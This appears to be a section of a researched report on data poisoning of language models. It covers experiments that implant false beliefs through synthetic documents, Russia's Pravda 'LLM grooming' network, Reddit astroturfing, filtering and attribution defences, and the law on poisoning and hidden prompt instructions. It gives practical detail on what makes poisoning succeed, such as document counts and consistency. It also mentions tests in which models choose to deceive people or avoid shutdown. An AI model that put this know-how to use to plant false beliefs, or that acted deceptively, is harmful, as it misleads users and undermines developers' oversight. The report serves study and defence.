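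Slocum and colleagues found that models usually began to adopt a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Documents that stated the claim directly and agreed with one another worked best, and looking realistic mattered much less. More varied documents made the model apply the claim more broadly. Larger models were at least as susceptible as smaller ones.

People who retell a joke vary its wording, but they also change its details. If half of them say that the clock in Lower Wobbleton runs on custard and the other half say gravy, a model will learn either claim less strongly than it would learn a single claim from the same number of consistent documents. Absurdity is a bigger problem, because it makes a joke worth sharing but also harder to implant. The story of the rabid vice president contradicts thousands of reports about a living person, whereas praise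 for a mediocre steakhouse contradicts only some restaurant reviews. Of the real pranks, the steakhouse campaign is therefore the closest to something a model might learn as fact.

The document counts from fine-tuning don't apply directly to pretraining. Half of the documents in each fine-tuning run were about the false claim, and the researchers trained on them last, so no later training could overwrite them. In pretraining, the same documents would be a tiny part of the corpus, and post-training might remove most of their effect, as it did in the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested.

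### Does a model learn a joke as a joke?

Models are trained on a great deal of satire and may learn to tell it from news. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn that some claims appear in comic forums and not in encyclopedias. A model trained on r/poisonai could learn that members of that forum say the vice president is dead, yet not repeat the claim when a user asks.

Slocum and colleagues tested a stronger version of this idea by labelling their documents as false. In one test, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make AI models believe something false. In another, the notice also explained which parts were untrue. The labels weakened the model's belief in the most blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. When asked, the model easily identified such documents as untrustworthy, but it evidently did not apply this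 ability while learning from them.

A different kind of label, an instruction to pretend that certain false facts were true, did work. The researchers put this instruction at the start of the training conversations. When they later asked questions without it, the model no longer gave the false answers. The model may have learned to give them only when told to pretend, because the instruction explained them. This resembles the bird experiment, in which the model came to link its old-fashioned answers to one user's name.

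If that is right, a joke is safest to train on when the surrounding text includes something that reliably appears alongside false statements, such as the name of a satirical forum. A note saying "just kidding" may protect a model less than it protects a reader. A copy of the joke on another site may also leave out the forum's name and the laughing replies.

How reliable a source appeared made little difference to whether the model absorbed its claims. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model absorbed the claims about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday words made some difference, but it also made the documents vaguer. The researchers cite earlier work in which models favoured trustworthy-looking sources when claims conflicted. In their own experiment, every document agreed about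 the claim, so there was less need to choose between sources.

These tests don't show whether fact-checks elsewhere in a corpus would cancel out a hoax, because the labels were attached to the false documents and a fact-check is usually a separate article. The evidence on separate articles is indirect. Slocum and colleagues also cite research in which models resolved conflicts in favour of the more frequent claim. By that standard, the 2011 warning about Facebook charges would easily have outweighed plain corrections, since it appeared about 2,500 times as often.

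Deduplication could reverse that advantage. Most copies of the warning were pasted text, which a developer might reduce to a few documents. Journalists write their fact-checks separately and in different words, so after deduplication the fact-checks might outnumber the remaining copies of the warning. They would still have to pass the quality filter, and at least one widely used filter seems to score news articles too low. Whether fact-checks protect a model therefore probably depends as much on the developer's filters as on how many people write fact-checks.

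### Popular posts and general decline

Poison Fountain's organisers want to make models worse at everything. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether popular social media posts might do this unintentionally. From a collection of a million tweets, they chose junk posts, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotations, and comparison posts, with more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. They further trained four models, with 500 million to 8 billion weights, on about 1.2 million tokens of either junk or comparison posts, then gave them a short round of post-training.

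They also trained the largest model, Llama 3 8B, on mixtures of the two kinds of post. The table shows its scores on school science questions that it had to answer step by step.

| Share of junk in the further training | Score |
|---|---|
| No training on tweets | 77.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 |
| 20% | 71.2 |
| 50% | 69.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 |

Most of the drop from 72.1 to 57.2 happened when junk made up more than half of the data. At 20% junk, the score was less than a point lower than with none. Training on long, unpopular tweets also lowered the score by about five points from its level before the experiment, so some of the harm came from training on tweets of any kind. No developer would finish training a model only on short, popular posts, and ordinary filters would discard many of them for being too short.

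Popularity seemed to matter in itself. The gap between the junk model and the comparison model was 16.6 points when the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, and 10 points when they selected by length alone. The model could not see how many people had liked a post, so popular posts presumably differ from ignored ones in other ways. The researchers found that a smaller vocabulary did not explain the effect.

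The junk-trained model answered without any reasoning steps in 84% of its failures, so much of the decline may have been a habit of answering briefly, learned from brief posts. But even after post-training on ten times as many examples, it still scored more than 17 points below the original model. Xing and colleagues conclude that the change affected more than the format of its answers, though more extensive post-training, of the kind commercial developers use, might repair it.

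The experiment suggests that a single joke is unlikely to damage a model. If all 470,000 exact copies of the Facebook post about health care had entered Olmo 3's web data as separate documents, they would have made up 0.015% of it. A large number of different short posts might have some effect on a model whose developer filtered the data carelessly.

### Why general decline depends on the share of poison

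A backdoor can depend on the number of poisoned documents while general decline depends on their share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured decline by pretraining models in pairs that differed only in whether some of the text was corrupted. They tested each pair on clean text and calculated how much higher the poisoned model's perplexity was:

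Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the share of poisoned text, P is perplexity, and C and a are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as ε falls.

The researchers measured values of the exponent a that were not whole numbers and that changed with the size of the model and the length of training, although they had proved that under standard assumptions of smoothness a has to be a whole number, and normally 2. A simple argument suggests why it should be 2. A little poison shifts the model's weights away from their best values for clean text by a distance proportional to ε. Near those best values the error curve is flat, like the bottom of a bowl, so the error grows with the square of the distance. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter.

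Their explanation is that a system that limits the influence of rare, extreme examples keeps out some poison but loses some useful information. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is, and this can produce a fractional exponent. In a simplified model that can be solved exactly, the exponent is q / (q + 2) when the system has to learn about as many things as it has examples, and 2 − 2/q when examples are plentiful. A higher q means that extreme examples are rarer. If q is 3, cutting the poison to a tenth reduces the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and about 22 in the second.

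The researchers hypothesize that this simplified model applies to real language models. They used higher shares of poison than backdoor studies do, to produce a measurable decline. Their results are compatible with the 250-document finding because general decline, unlike a backdoor, requires enough poison to compete with all the clean text, so the number of documents needed grows with the corpus.

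### Stories about AI and how models behave

Models also learn from the web what AI systems are supposed to be like. People who post Spiralist manifestos for future models are counting on this, and so are writers who hope to improve those models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. One was what a developer would want, and the other was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding a shutdown.

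For some models, the researchers added AI-written documents in which an AI faced similar situations and chose well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. Some test questions covered situations in the added documents, and the others came from textbooks that the researchers had set aside.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
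|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Examples of good behaviour had a far larger effect than examples of bad behaviour. The documents about bad behaviour raised misaligned choices by six points in situations they covered, but not on the textbook questions. After identical post-training, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. Some of the harm lasted when they added the documents only near the end of pretraining, but someone who posts on the web can't choose when a model will be trained on the post.

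The benefit of good examples persisted after post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The test used multiple-choice questions, the models were well behind the best current ones, and the researchers had the resources to train only one model of each kind. A model that picks the right answer on such a test might still act differently when it has a real task and real tools.

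A campaign of manifestos probably couldn't do the same, because of the amount of text required. The researchers wrote more than seven million documents of each kind, an average of about 2,800 for every situation. Lopez's largest estimate for Spiralism is tens of thousands of cases, so matching the seven million would take hundreds of posts per case, and the posts would have to get past the filters. Essayists who want future models to be wiser would also have to produce text on that scale.

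There is enough ordinary writing about AI to affect a model. The researchers' filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including news, research and fiction about evil machines. Removing that data cut misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. The filter also removed neutral and positive discussion, so the difference can't be attributed to frightening stories alone. But it suggests that millions of people who were only telling each other stories about robots have already influenced models' behavior more than any known prank or protest has.

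## Telling human-spread poison from bot-spread poison

A planted claim can affect a model in the same way whether people or bots posted it, but the two kinds of campaign leave different evidence. A platform such as Reddit can see when an account opened, where it connects from and which other accounts it votes for, so it can remove bots before a crawler arrives. A model's developer usually has only the text, the web address and the crawl date. Many platform defences target fake accounts and do little about a joke that thousands of real people enjoy, although a joke that popular is hard to keep secret.

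### What defenders look for

Reddit checks accounts at sign-up and uses language models to find coordinated behaviour and artificial hype, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). The table compares six common signals in human-spread and bot-spread campaigns.

| Signal | Bot campaign | Voluntary sharing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
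| Account history | New accounts, or accounts that discuss little else | Mostly older accounts with varied interests | Genuine newcomers look suspicious |
| Synchronised timing | Many posts within minutes, or on a regular schedule | Bursts after a news report or a post by a large account | A popular joke can look coordinated |
| Shared networks | Accounts that share devices or internet addresses | Separate connections, but overlapping friends and forums | Families and universities share connections too |
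| Repeated wording | One text or template across many accounts | Many exact copies, plus small edits | Copypasta looks like spam |
| Machine-like style | Uniform prose or clumsy translation | Slang, in-jokes and typing mistakes | People also post text that a chatbot wrote |
| Content | A claim or product that the operator wants to promote | Possibly the same claim | It doesn't show who posted it |

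Repeated wording is an especially unreliable sign of bots. Real people on Facebook made 470,000 identical copies of one version of the health-care meme, and a crude botnet would produce the same pattern. The differences between copies may be more useful. People mostly alter the beginning and end of a text they paste, whereas software that fills in a template tends to change the same few words each time, such as the name of a town. This contrast is an inference from research on memes and repeated web text, and it would need testing before anyone relied on it to catch bots.

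Platforms publish little about how often such signals are wrong. In July 2026 Reddit announced that its systems had caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20% in a year. The company said it was detecting more spam because its tools had improved, not because spam had increased greatly. These figures don't show how much spam Reddit missed or how many genuine posts it removed by mistake. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has acknowledged that automated writing is harder to tell from human writing than it was when the site opened in 2005, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026).

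One experiment gives a rough overall miss rate for Reddit's defences. Researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to run 34 accounts on the site. The Washington Post (2025) reported that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts without telling whoever ran the accounts. The other 13 kept posting, a miss rate of 38%. Even if these accounts were typical, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 55%, and Reddit has changed its tools since then. The experiment also doesn't show which signals led Reddit to ban the 21 accounts, or how many real people the same checks would have banned.

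Better bot detection would do little to stop human-spread poison. If 10,000 people share a joke and a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine accounts, it will hide 100 copies and leave 9,900. A more accurate detector would leave even more, because it would wrongly flag fewer real people.

### The Pravda network

The best-known campaign of bot-spread text aimed at AI is the Pravda network, a group of websites that repost material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, nearly 10,000 a day.

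Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them, and Resilience Media describes them as clunky, mistranslated and hard to navigate. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network was writing mainly for AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming". That conclusion is plausible but rests on circumstantial evidence. An operator might also publish millions of unread articles to influence search rankings or to impress whoever pays for them.

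The network has nearly every mark of a machine-run campaign, including huge volume, recycled text and poor translation. It also uses its own websites, so its domains can be listed. *The Digital Poisoners* (Brandizzi) lists 306 domains associated with the network and reports a search for them in 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents. The search took 1,482 hours of processor time, or about two months on a single core, which is very little for a company that trains language models.

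In April 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published an audit of how much of this material Common Crawl had collected. *Pravda in the pipeline* reports roughly 40,000 items from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion items. Even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

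The audit could not establish whether any model had learned from these pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The researchers therefore used older propaganda, giving the model the opening of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

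The model failed the same test on Reliable Russian News, a site run by a separate Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. The number of archived pages is evidently a poor predictor of what a model memorises. DFRLab attributes the RT result to heavy archiving, but other websites may also have copied the article, and a developer may remove repeated captures of the same page.

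DFRLab is too confident in predicting that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. If a developer kept 1.2% of the 40,000 pages, the same share as was kept of Olmo 3's web documents overall, about 480 would remain. That would be enough for a simple backdoor, but news articles contain no trigger, and these would compete with an enormous amount of other reporting on the war in Ukraine.

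### The dispute over what chatbots repeat

The most widely quoted figure about the network's influence comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In March 2025 it tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources* reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33.55% of their answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest. Seven of the chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, which suggests that they found them through web search. The test therefore doesn't establish the article's claim that the network's output is "now incorporated into" the models.

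*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal, reached a very different figure. In April 2025 its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions. They put each question to each chatbot eight times, four from Britain and four from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, but just four of those used the link to support a false claim.

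The results differ partly because only five of the study's 13 questions came from NewsGuard. The study also argues that NewsGuard used obscure questions meant to get past the chatbots' safeguards, did not publish all of them, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. These are serious objections to the 33% figure. The 5% figure is limited too, because asking 13 questions repeatedly is much less informative than asking 416 separate ones. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda, since few people ask about these stories.

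All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers attribute the citations to data voids (subjects with little reliable information) rather than successful grooming. They argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited the network on a wider range of questions.

This argument is persuasive for broad claims about the war, which chatbots rarely got wrong, but weaker for obscure ones. The study acknowledges that someone who floods the web with false stories can benefit from a data void or even create one, so both explanations can be true. A model trained on Pravda articles would also be most likely to repeat them on topics where it had learned nothing else. Since these chatbots could search the web, neither study can separate what they had learned in training from what they looked up. The evidence so far shows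 that the network sometimes affects retrieval, but its effect on training is unknown.

### Marketing on a biohacking forum

Companies promoted peptides on Reddit's r/biohackers using a method somewhere between a botnet and a crowd of volunteers. The forum has about 830,000 members who discuss supplements and experimental drugs, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. Its moderators found that companies were trying to get favourable mentions into chatbots' answers by joining, and sometimes starting, discussions in which real members gave sincere opinions.

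The usual signals were not much help in telling people from bots. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) describes accounts that already had ordinary-looking histories, as well as real people whom companies paid to post. In some campaigns, companies had built communities that rewarded members for promoting a brand. Paid posters write like other people and use normal connections. PPC Land also quotes a marketing firm that advertises "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts", so some of the competing promotion was probably automated.

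One moderator said that spotting the campaigns had become a matter of "pattern recognition", but worried about punishing members who had done nothing wrong. Jacobs, who quotes the same moderator in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, adds that the difficulty is both the number of posts and how well they blend into normal conversation. Someone who has had good results from a supplement may write the same thing a company would pay for.

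In late May 2026 the moderators stopped trying to judge every poster and restricted the subject instead. Members could no longer start separate discussions about peptides or hormone replacement therapy and had to use weekly threads. This made the posts easier to supervise, but it also restricted everyone with an honest question about hormones.

Advertisements can be easier to catch than jokes because they have to mention the product. On a large skincare forum, a member noticed an account that praised the same product in unrelated discussions, and the moderators began holding for review every post that named the brand. They did not need to find out whether a person, an agency or a bot had written the posts.

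The peptide companies were targeting retrieval, but PPC Land suggests that older posts have also entered training data. Reddit's licensing deals make this likely, though nobody has shown that these posts changed a model.

### Why rules against fake accounts don't reach r/poisonai

Reddit had not shut down r/poisonai by August 2026, when a spokesperson described the company's defences to Gray. The spokesperson said that recent improvements were blocking 23 million views of spam a day, and repeated the July figures for spam caught and users' exposure. In the remarks Gray quotes, the spokesperson doesn't mention r/poisonai or give a reason for leaving it open, though an obvious one would be that it is satire.

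Reddit's published rules also don't fit the forum well. The spokesperson cited a policy against AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events or is passed off as human. A member who writes a false report about the vice president by hand has not broken that rule, though one who gets a chatbot to write it might have. Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026) reports that the company's spam rule targets "repeated or unsolicited mass engagement", but members of r/poisonai post in a forum that exists for such stories, where other members want to read them.

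Identity checks don't help either. Reddit asks for verification when it suspects an account is automated, and removes nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, according to Global Dating Insights (2026). A real person who jokes about rabies will pass verification, and votes from people who like the joke are authentic.

Reddit could write a rule against false claims by real users, but it has been reluctant to police them. When several moderators urged the company to remove misinformation about COVID-19 in August 2021, it replied that "dissent is a part of Reddit" (Vanian, 2021, *Reddit defends allowing COVID-19 misinformation to spread on its forums*). Those posts could have affected people's health, whereas a reader of r/poisonai is unlikely to believe that the vice president was 205. A rule against false statements meant to fool a machine would also require moderators to judge each poster's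 intent.

### Why popular jokes are easier to notice

Human-spread poison is easier to catch by means other than rules about accounts. A text has to be public to spread widely, and members of r/poisonai announce their purpose in the forum's name. Reporters, researchers and AI companies can read every post. A developer can exclude the whole forum by name, but has to maintain a list of hundreds of domains to exclude the Pravda network.

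Popularity also attracts fact-checkers, as it did with the rabies story. A bot-run website may go unnoticed for longer because it has almost no readers to complain. However, the Pravda network published so much that it eventually drew the attention of a government agency, several research groups and the European Union. A small bot campaign could avoid that attention.

A defender who knows about a joke can search for copies elsewhere. Copypasta is easy to find with a text search, and even people who rewrite the rabies story usually keep the vice president and the disease. Fact-checkers have often collected several versions already. Blocking r/poisonai would still leave the article on WKNA49, so a developer would also need to search for the claim itself.

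All this applies best to openly hostile jokes, whose carriers know they are trying to fool a machine and enjoy saying so. It applies less well when carriers don't suspect that they are spreading poison. People who repeat the limerick about Lower Wobbleton have no forum where they discuss poisoning AI and no plan for a journalist to uncover. If a moderator asked, they would truthfully say they just liked the rhyme. Fact-checkers are also unlikely to investigate a claim that a clock runs on custard, because believing it harms nobody.

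The London steakhouse prank falls between these cases, because a tourist who repeated the recommendation might not have known it was a joke. The sudden praise for an unremarkable chain was a clue. People who don't know they are spreading poison can't reveal it, so a defender may have to rely on similar oddities in the text. But once somebody identifies the payload, the public copies are as easy to search for as those of any other joke.

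### Campaigns that mix people and bots

Many campaigns soon involve both bots and people. A botnet can post a text and upvote it until it attracts attention, and people then repeat it because they find it funny or believe it. Suppose 200 bots post a claim and 5,000 people then copy it. If the platform deletes every bot, it removes less than 4% of the copies. Catching the bots before anyone copied the claim would have prevented far more.

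Pravda's articles have also spread beyond the network's own sites. DFRLab and CheckFirst, a Finnish research company, found the network's domains cited on Wikipedia and in Community Notes, the explanations X users add to other people's posts. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) warns that this exposes a wider audience to false claims. A developer who blocks the network's domains would still collect the Wikipedia articles that cite them. Some of those articles may cite Pravda only to describe its propaganda, so a link alone doesn't show that an article repeats a false claim.

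A campaign can also spread from people to bots. WKNA49, an apparently automated news site, picked up the rabies story from people on Reddit. An investigator who looked only at the site might have mistaken the Reddit users' joke for a bot campaign.

Classifying individual copies is more useful than classifying whole campaigns. A platform can suspend the automated accounts and leave the human ones alone. A developer who wants to keep a poisoned claim out of a model has to deal with copies from both, and usually can't tell them apart.

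### Screening the text itself

Developers can avoid that problem by judging what a text contains instead of who posted it. Bergmanis and colleagues did this for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion weights that a Latvian company trained on 34 European languages. They first removed websites listed as disinformation sources, including the Pravda network. They considered removing sites under EU sanctions a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

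They still found a lot of propaganda in the remaining Russian text. To remove it, they used a program that sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups according to which words tend to appear together, then discarded the groups whose typical words concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The researchers knew of no earlier language model whose developers had filtered propaganda this way.

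The second step filtered text by topic, whether or not a bot wrote it. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine and restricts what people may say about LGBT rights, so Russian text on these subjects is one-sided even when ordinary people wrote it. A bot detector would have kept a Moscow resident's sincere post, but the topic filter discarded it along with the machine-made articles. It would also have discarded a Russian exile's criticism of the war if the program had put it in the same group.

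Bergmanis and colleagues did not train a second model without the filter, so they can't say how much difference it made. They warn that TildeOpen may still reflect some Russian propaganda, and they have not tested it for political bias.

Filtering out a whole topic, such as rabies or London restaurants, to remove one joke would also remove useful knowledge. A developer could instead search for claims that fact-checkers have identified, or have a language model examine doubtful documents before training. The second approach has some support from Slocum and colleagues, whose model could recognise false documents when asked. Any screen will miss some planted text and remove some honest writing, but one that recognises the custard clock works equally well on a villager's limerick, a paid post and a bot-written page.

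## Tracing the origin and assigning responsibility

A developer can remove a planted claim without knowing who planted it, but blaming somebody for it takes more evidence. An investigator would need to know where the text originated, which training documents changed the model, and who meant harm. Each answer can involve a different person. The person who wrote a joke may have meant no harm, other people may have made the copies that reached the model, and somebody who did mean harm may have had no effect on the model.

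### Finding where a meme began

Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, traced images rather than text. They collected 160 million images, mostly posted between July 2016 and July 2017, from Twitter, Reddit, the social network Gab and /pol/, 4chan's politics board. Their software gave each image a fingerprint of 64 values, designed to be similar for images that look alike. If two fingerprints differed in at most eight values, the images usually showed the same variant of a meme. The software grouped similar images and identified the memes by comparing each group with pictures on Know Your Meme.

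To estimate which community influenced which, the researchers used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The rate at which community k posts a meme at time t is

λₖ(t) = bₖ + Σ w(cᵢ → k) × g(t − tᵢ)

Here bₖ is the background rate, the rate at which community k would post the meme if there were no earlier posts in the data. The sum covers all earlier posts, each made in a community cᵢ at a time tᵢ. The weight w is the average number of extra posts in k that one such post causes, and g describes how that effect fades over time.

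Suppose somebody tweets a picture of the custard clock when an earlier Reddit post accounts for three quarters of Twitter's rate and the background accounts for the rest. The model gives a 75% probability that the Reddit post led to the tweet. If the Reddit post had a 60% chance of coming from /pol/, the tweet has a 45% chance of originating on /pol/, 30% on Reddit and 25% on Twitter.

By this measure, /pol/ was the largest outside influence on Reddit and Gab, mainly because its users posted so many memes. Every 100 memes posted there led to only about four posts elsewhere, compared with about 46 for The_Donald, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump.

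These probabilities come from timing, and Zannettou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know where anyone saw a meme. The background rate includes pictures that people brought from sites outside the study, so a meme from Facebook could appear to have begun on /pol/. The Twitter data was a 1% sample, which would usually miss a meme's first tweet.

In *A Web-Scale Analysis of the Community Origins of Image Memes*, Morina and Bernstein (2022) looked for each meme's first public posting. For a month they monitored every English-language meme community they could find on the public web, and they used reverse image search to exclude pictures that had appeared earlier. Memes that began in the best-connected 10% of communities accounted for 62% of all spread between communities, which contradicts the popular idea that most memes start in obscure forums. Some patterns reversed when they repeated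 the analysis within Reddit alone, so evidence from a single site can be misleading.

### Screenshots, private chats and deleted accounts

Both methods depend on copies that researchers can still find. A screenshot has no link to the original post, and a text search will miss the words in it. A joke pasted into a new post carries the new poster's name and a later date, so that person can look like its author. If a joke passes from Reddit through a private chat to X, the public record may make it look as if the joke started separately on each site.

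When someone deletes an account, the earliest copy may disappear while later ones remain. Zannettou and colleagues had to get 4chan's deleted discussions from an independent archive. They also found that Know Your Meme gave no known origin for 28% of its entries, even though its contributors research the history of memes.

Morina and Bernstein calculated that their main result about memes in general would hold even if they had missed many small communities. A particular meme may still have begun in a community they missed. An investigator can usually say only that a post is the earliest surviving public copy.

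### Matching an answer to training text

To find out which documents a model learned from, an investigator needs its training corpus, which most AI companies keep private. The developers of the Olmo models publish theirs. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 3.2 billion documents used to train one Olmo model for word-for-word matches with the model's answers. The tool uses an alphabetical index like the one Lee and colleagues used to find repeated passages, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each.

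If an Olmo model generated the claim that the church clock in Lower Wobbleton runs on custard, OLMoTrace could show that those words were in the model's training data and often give the page's web address. It could not show that the page caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as evidence of cause. The model might have learned the claim from a retelling in different words, which the tool would miss.

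*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code broke long matches into short fragments that many documents shared, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. Small changes to a copied joke would probably have the same effect.

Answers that come from retrieval are much easier to trace because the system can record which pages it used. DuckDuckGo's answer about rabies, for example, linked to the false article.

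### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how a model's answer would change if its developer had left one document out of training, without training the model again:

I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training document and q is the answer. The gradient g(z) measures how the model's error on the document changes as each weight changes, and g(q) measures the same thing for the answer. If the two gradients are similar, training on the document probably made the answer more likely. The formula corrects this comparison using H, the Hessian, which describes how the slope of the average training error changes as the weights change. Nobody can calculate this correction exactly for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

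Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on models small enough to train twice, once with the relevant sentences and once without. They checked whether each method picked out those sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were relevant. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact, here Paris and France. Many of the others mentioned only one, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

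A bus timetable that mentions Lower Wobbleton might therefore rank above the limerick about its clock. The timetable may have influenced the model, for instance by teaching it that the village exists, but nobody would hold the timetable's publisher responsible for what the model says about custard. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

Training a new model without the suspected documents gives better evidence. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues removed sentences that influence functions had ranked highly. This reduced a model's accuracy on grammar more than removing the same number of random sentences, so the rankings had some value. The check took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single chip, even though the models were small. Repeating it for a commercial model would take far more computing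 time.

Different attribution methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a lawsuit, each side's expert might do so.

### Why thousands of copies spread the blame

Suppose a model will repeat the custard claim if its training data contains at least 2,000 retellings, and 5,000 people have each written one. Removing any single retelling leaves 4,999, so the model still repeats the claim. By the test of removing one retelling at a time, nobody caused the answer, although removing all 5,000 would prevent it. Sindlinger and colleagues note that influence functions can miss such group effects. Real models don't have such a sharp threshold, but the effect of one retelling would probably still be too small to distinguish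 from chance differences between training runs.

One could instead divide the responsibility equally, which gives each person 0.02%. But someone who changed a few words for fun would then have the same share as the person who invented the claim to mislead a model. If the inventor's post was filtered out, the inventor would have no share at all. OLMoTrace wouldn't settle the matter either, because when more than ten documents contain a phrase it shows a random ten, and all ten might come from the villagers' friends.

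If one operator had posted all 5,000 retellings through bots, an investigator could treat them as a group and attribute the whole effect to that operator. The investigator would still have to prove who ran the accounts. Shared servers, domain registrations and payment records can help with this, but people who repeat a joke independently have no such links.

The French agency VIGINUM connected the Pravda network's websites with TigerWeb, a web company in Crimea. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) lists the network as a state-level case of poisoning. To link the company to a government, an investigator needs more than technical evidence, such as records of payments or orders. A shared server alone is weak evidence, because a hosting company may rent the same machine to many unrelated customers.

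### Content credentials

Content credentials are records that cameras, editing programs and AI image generators can attach to a file. The record may include the device or program used, the date and later edits. A digital signature links the record to a fingerprint of the file, so anyone can check whether the file or the record has changed since signing.

These credentials could help establish which version of an image came first, if they survive. A screenshot is a new file without the original's credentials, and many websites remove them from uploaded images. Credentials are also far less useful for copypasta, because people copy the words without the file.

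Even a complete record doesn't show a person's motive. It might prove that somebody made a picture of the custard clock on a particular phone in March, but it would be the same whether they wanted to amuse friends or mislead a chatbot. The signature also doesn't show that the caption is true.

Developers could keep better records. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, urged researchers to design AI systems with later investigations in mind. A developer who recorded each document's web address, crawl date and removed duplicates could at least find the people who had posted a claim. Establishing their intentions would require other evidence, such as private messages, payments or a public statement.

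### Computer-misuse law

No court in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to have ruled on whether it is a crime to post text that a developer later uses for training. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?* (2026), reprinted from The Conversation, says that American and British computer-crime laws may apply but that the legal position of individuals is unclear.

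In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) concluded that poisoning probably violates this provision because it impairs the integrity of an AI system. They were considering users who feed bad input directly to a system that learns from them, as people did with Tay. Someone who posts a joke on Reddit doesn't send it to an AI company, though the company's own crawler may collect it months later.

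Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, sees the same difficulty with instructions that people hide on web pages for AI agents to read. That attack doesn't change the model's weights, but its harm also depends on what a machine does with text it finds. The Act also prohibits unauthorised access, which the Supreme Court linked in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) to whether a "gate" was closed to the user. Khanna points out that someone who plants text on their own page passes no gate. The law firm Proskauer adds that a federal appeals court found that the idea of access "without authorization" doesn't apply to public websites.

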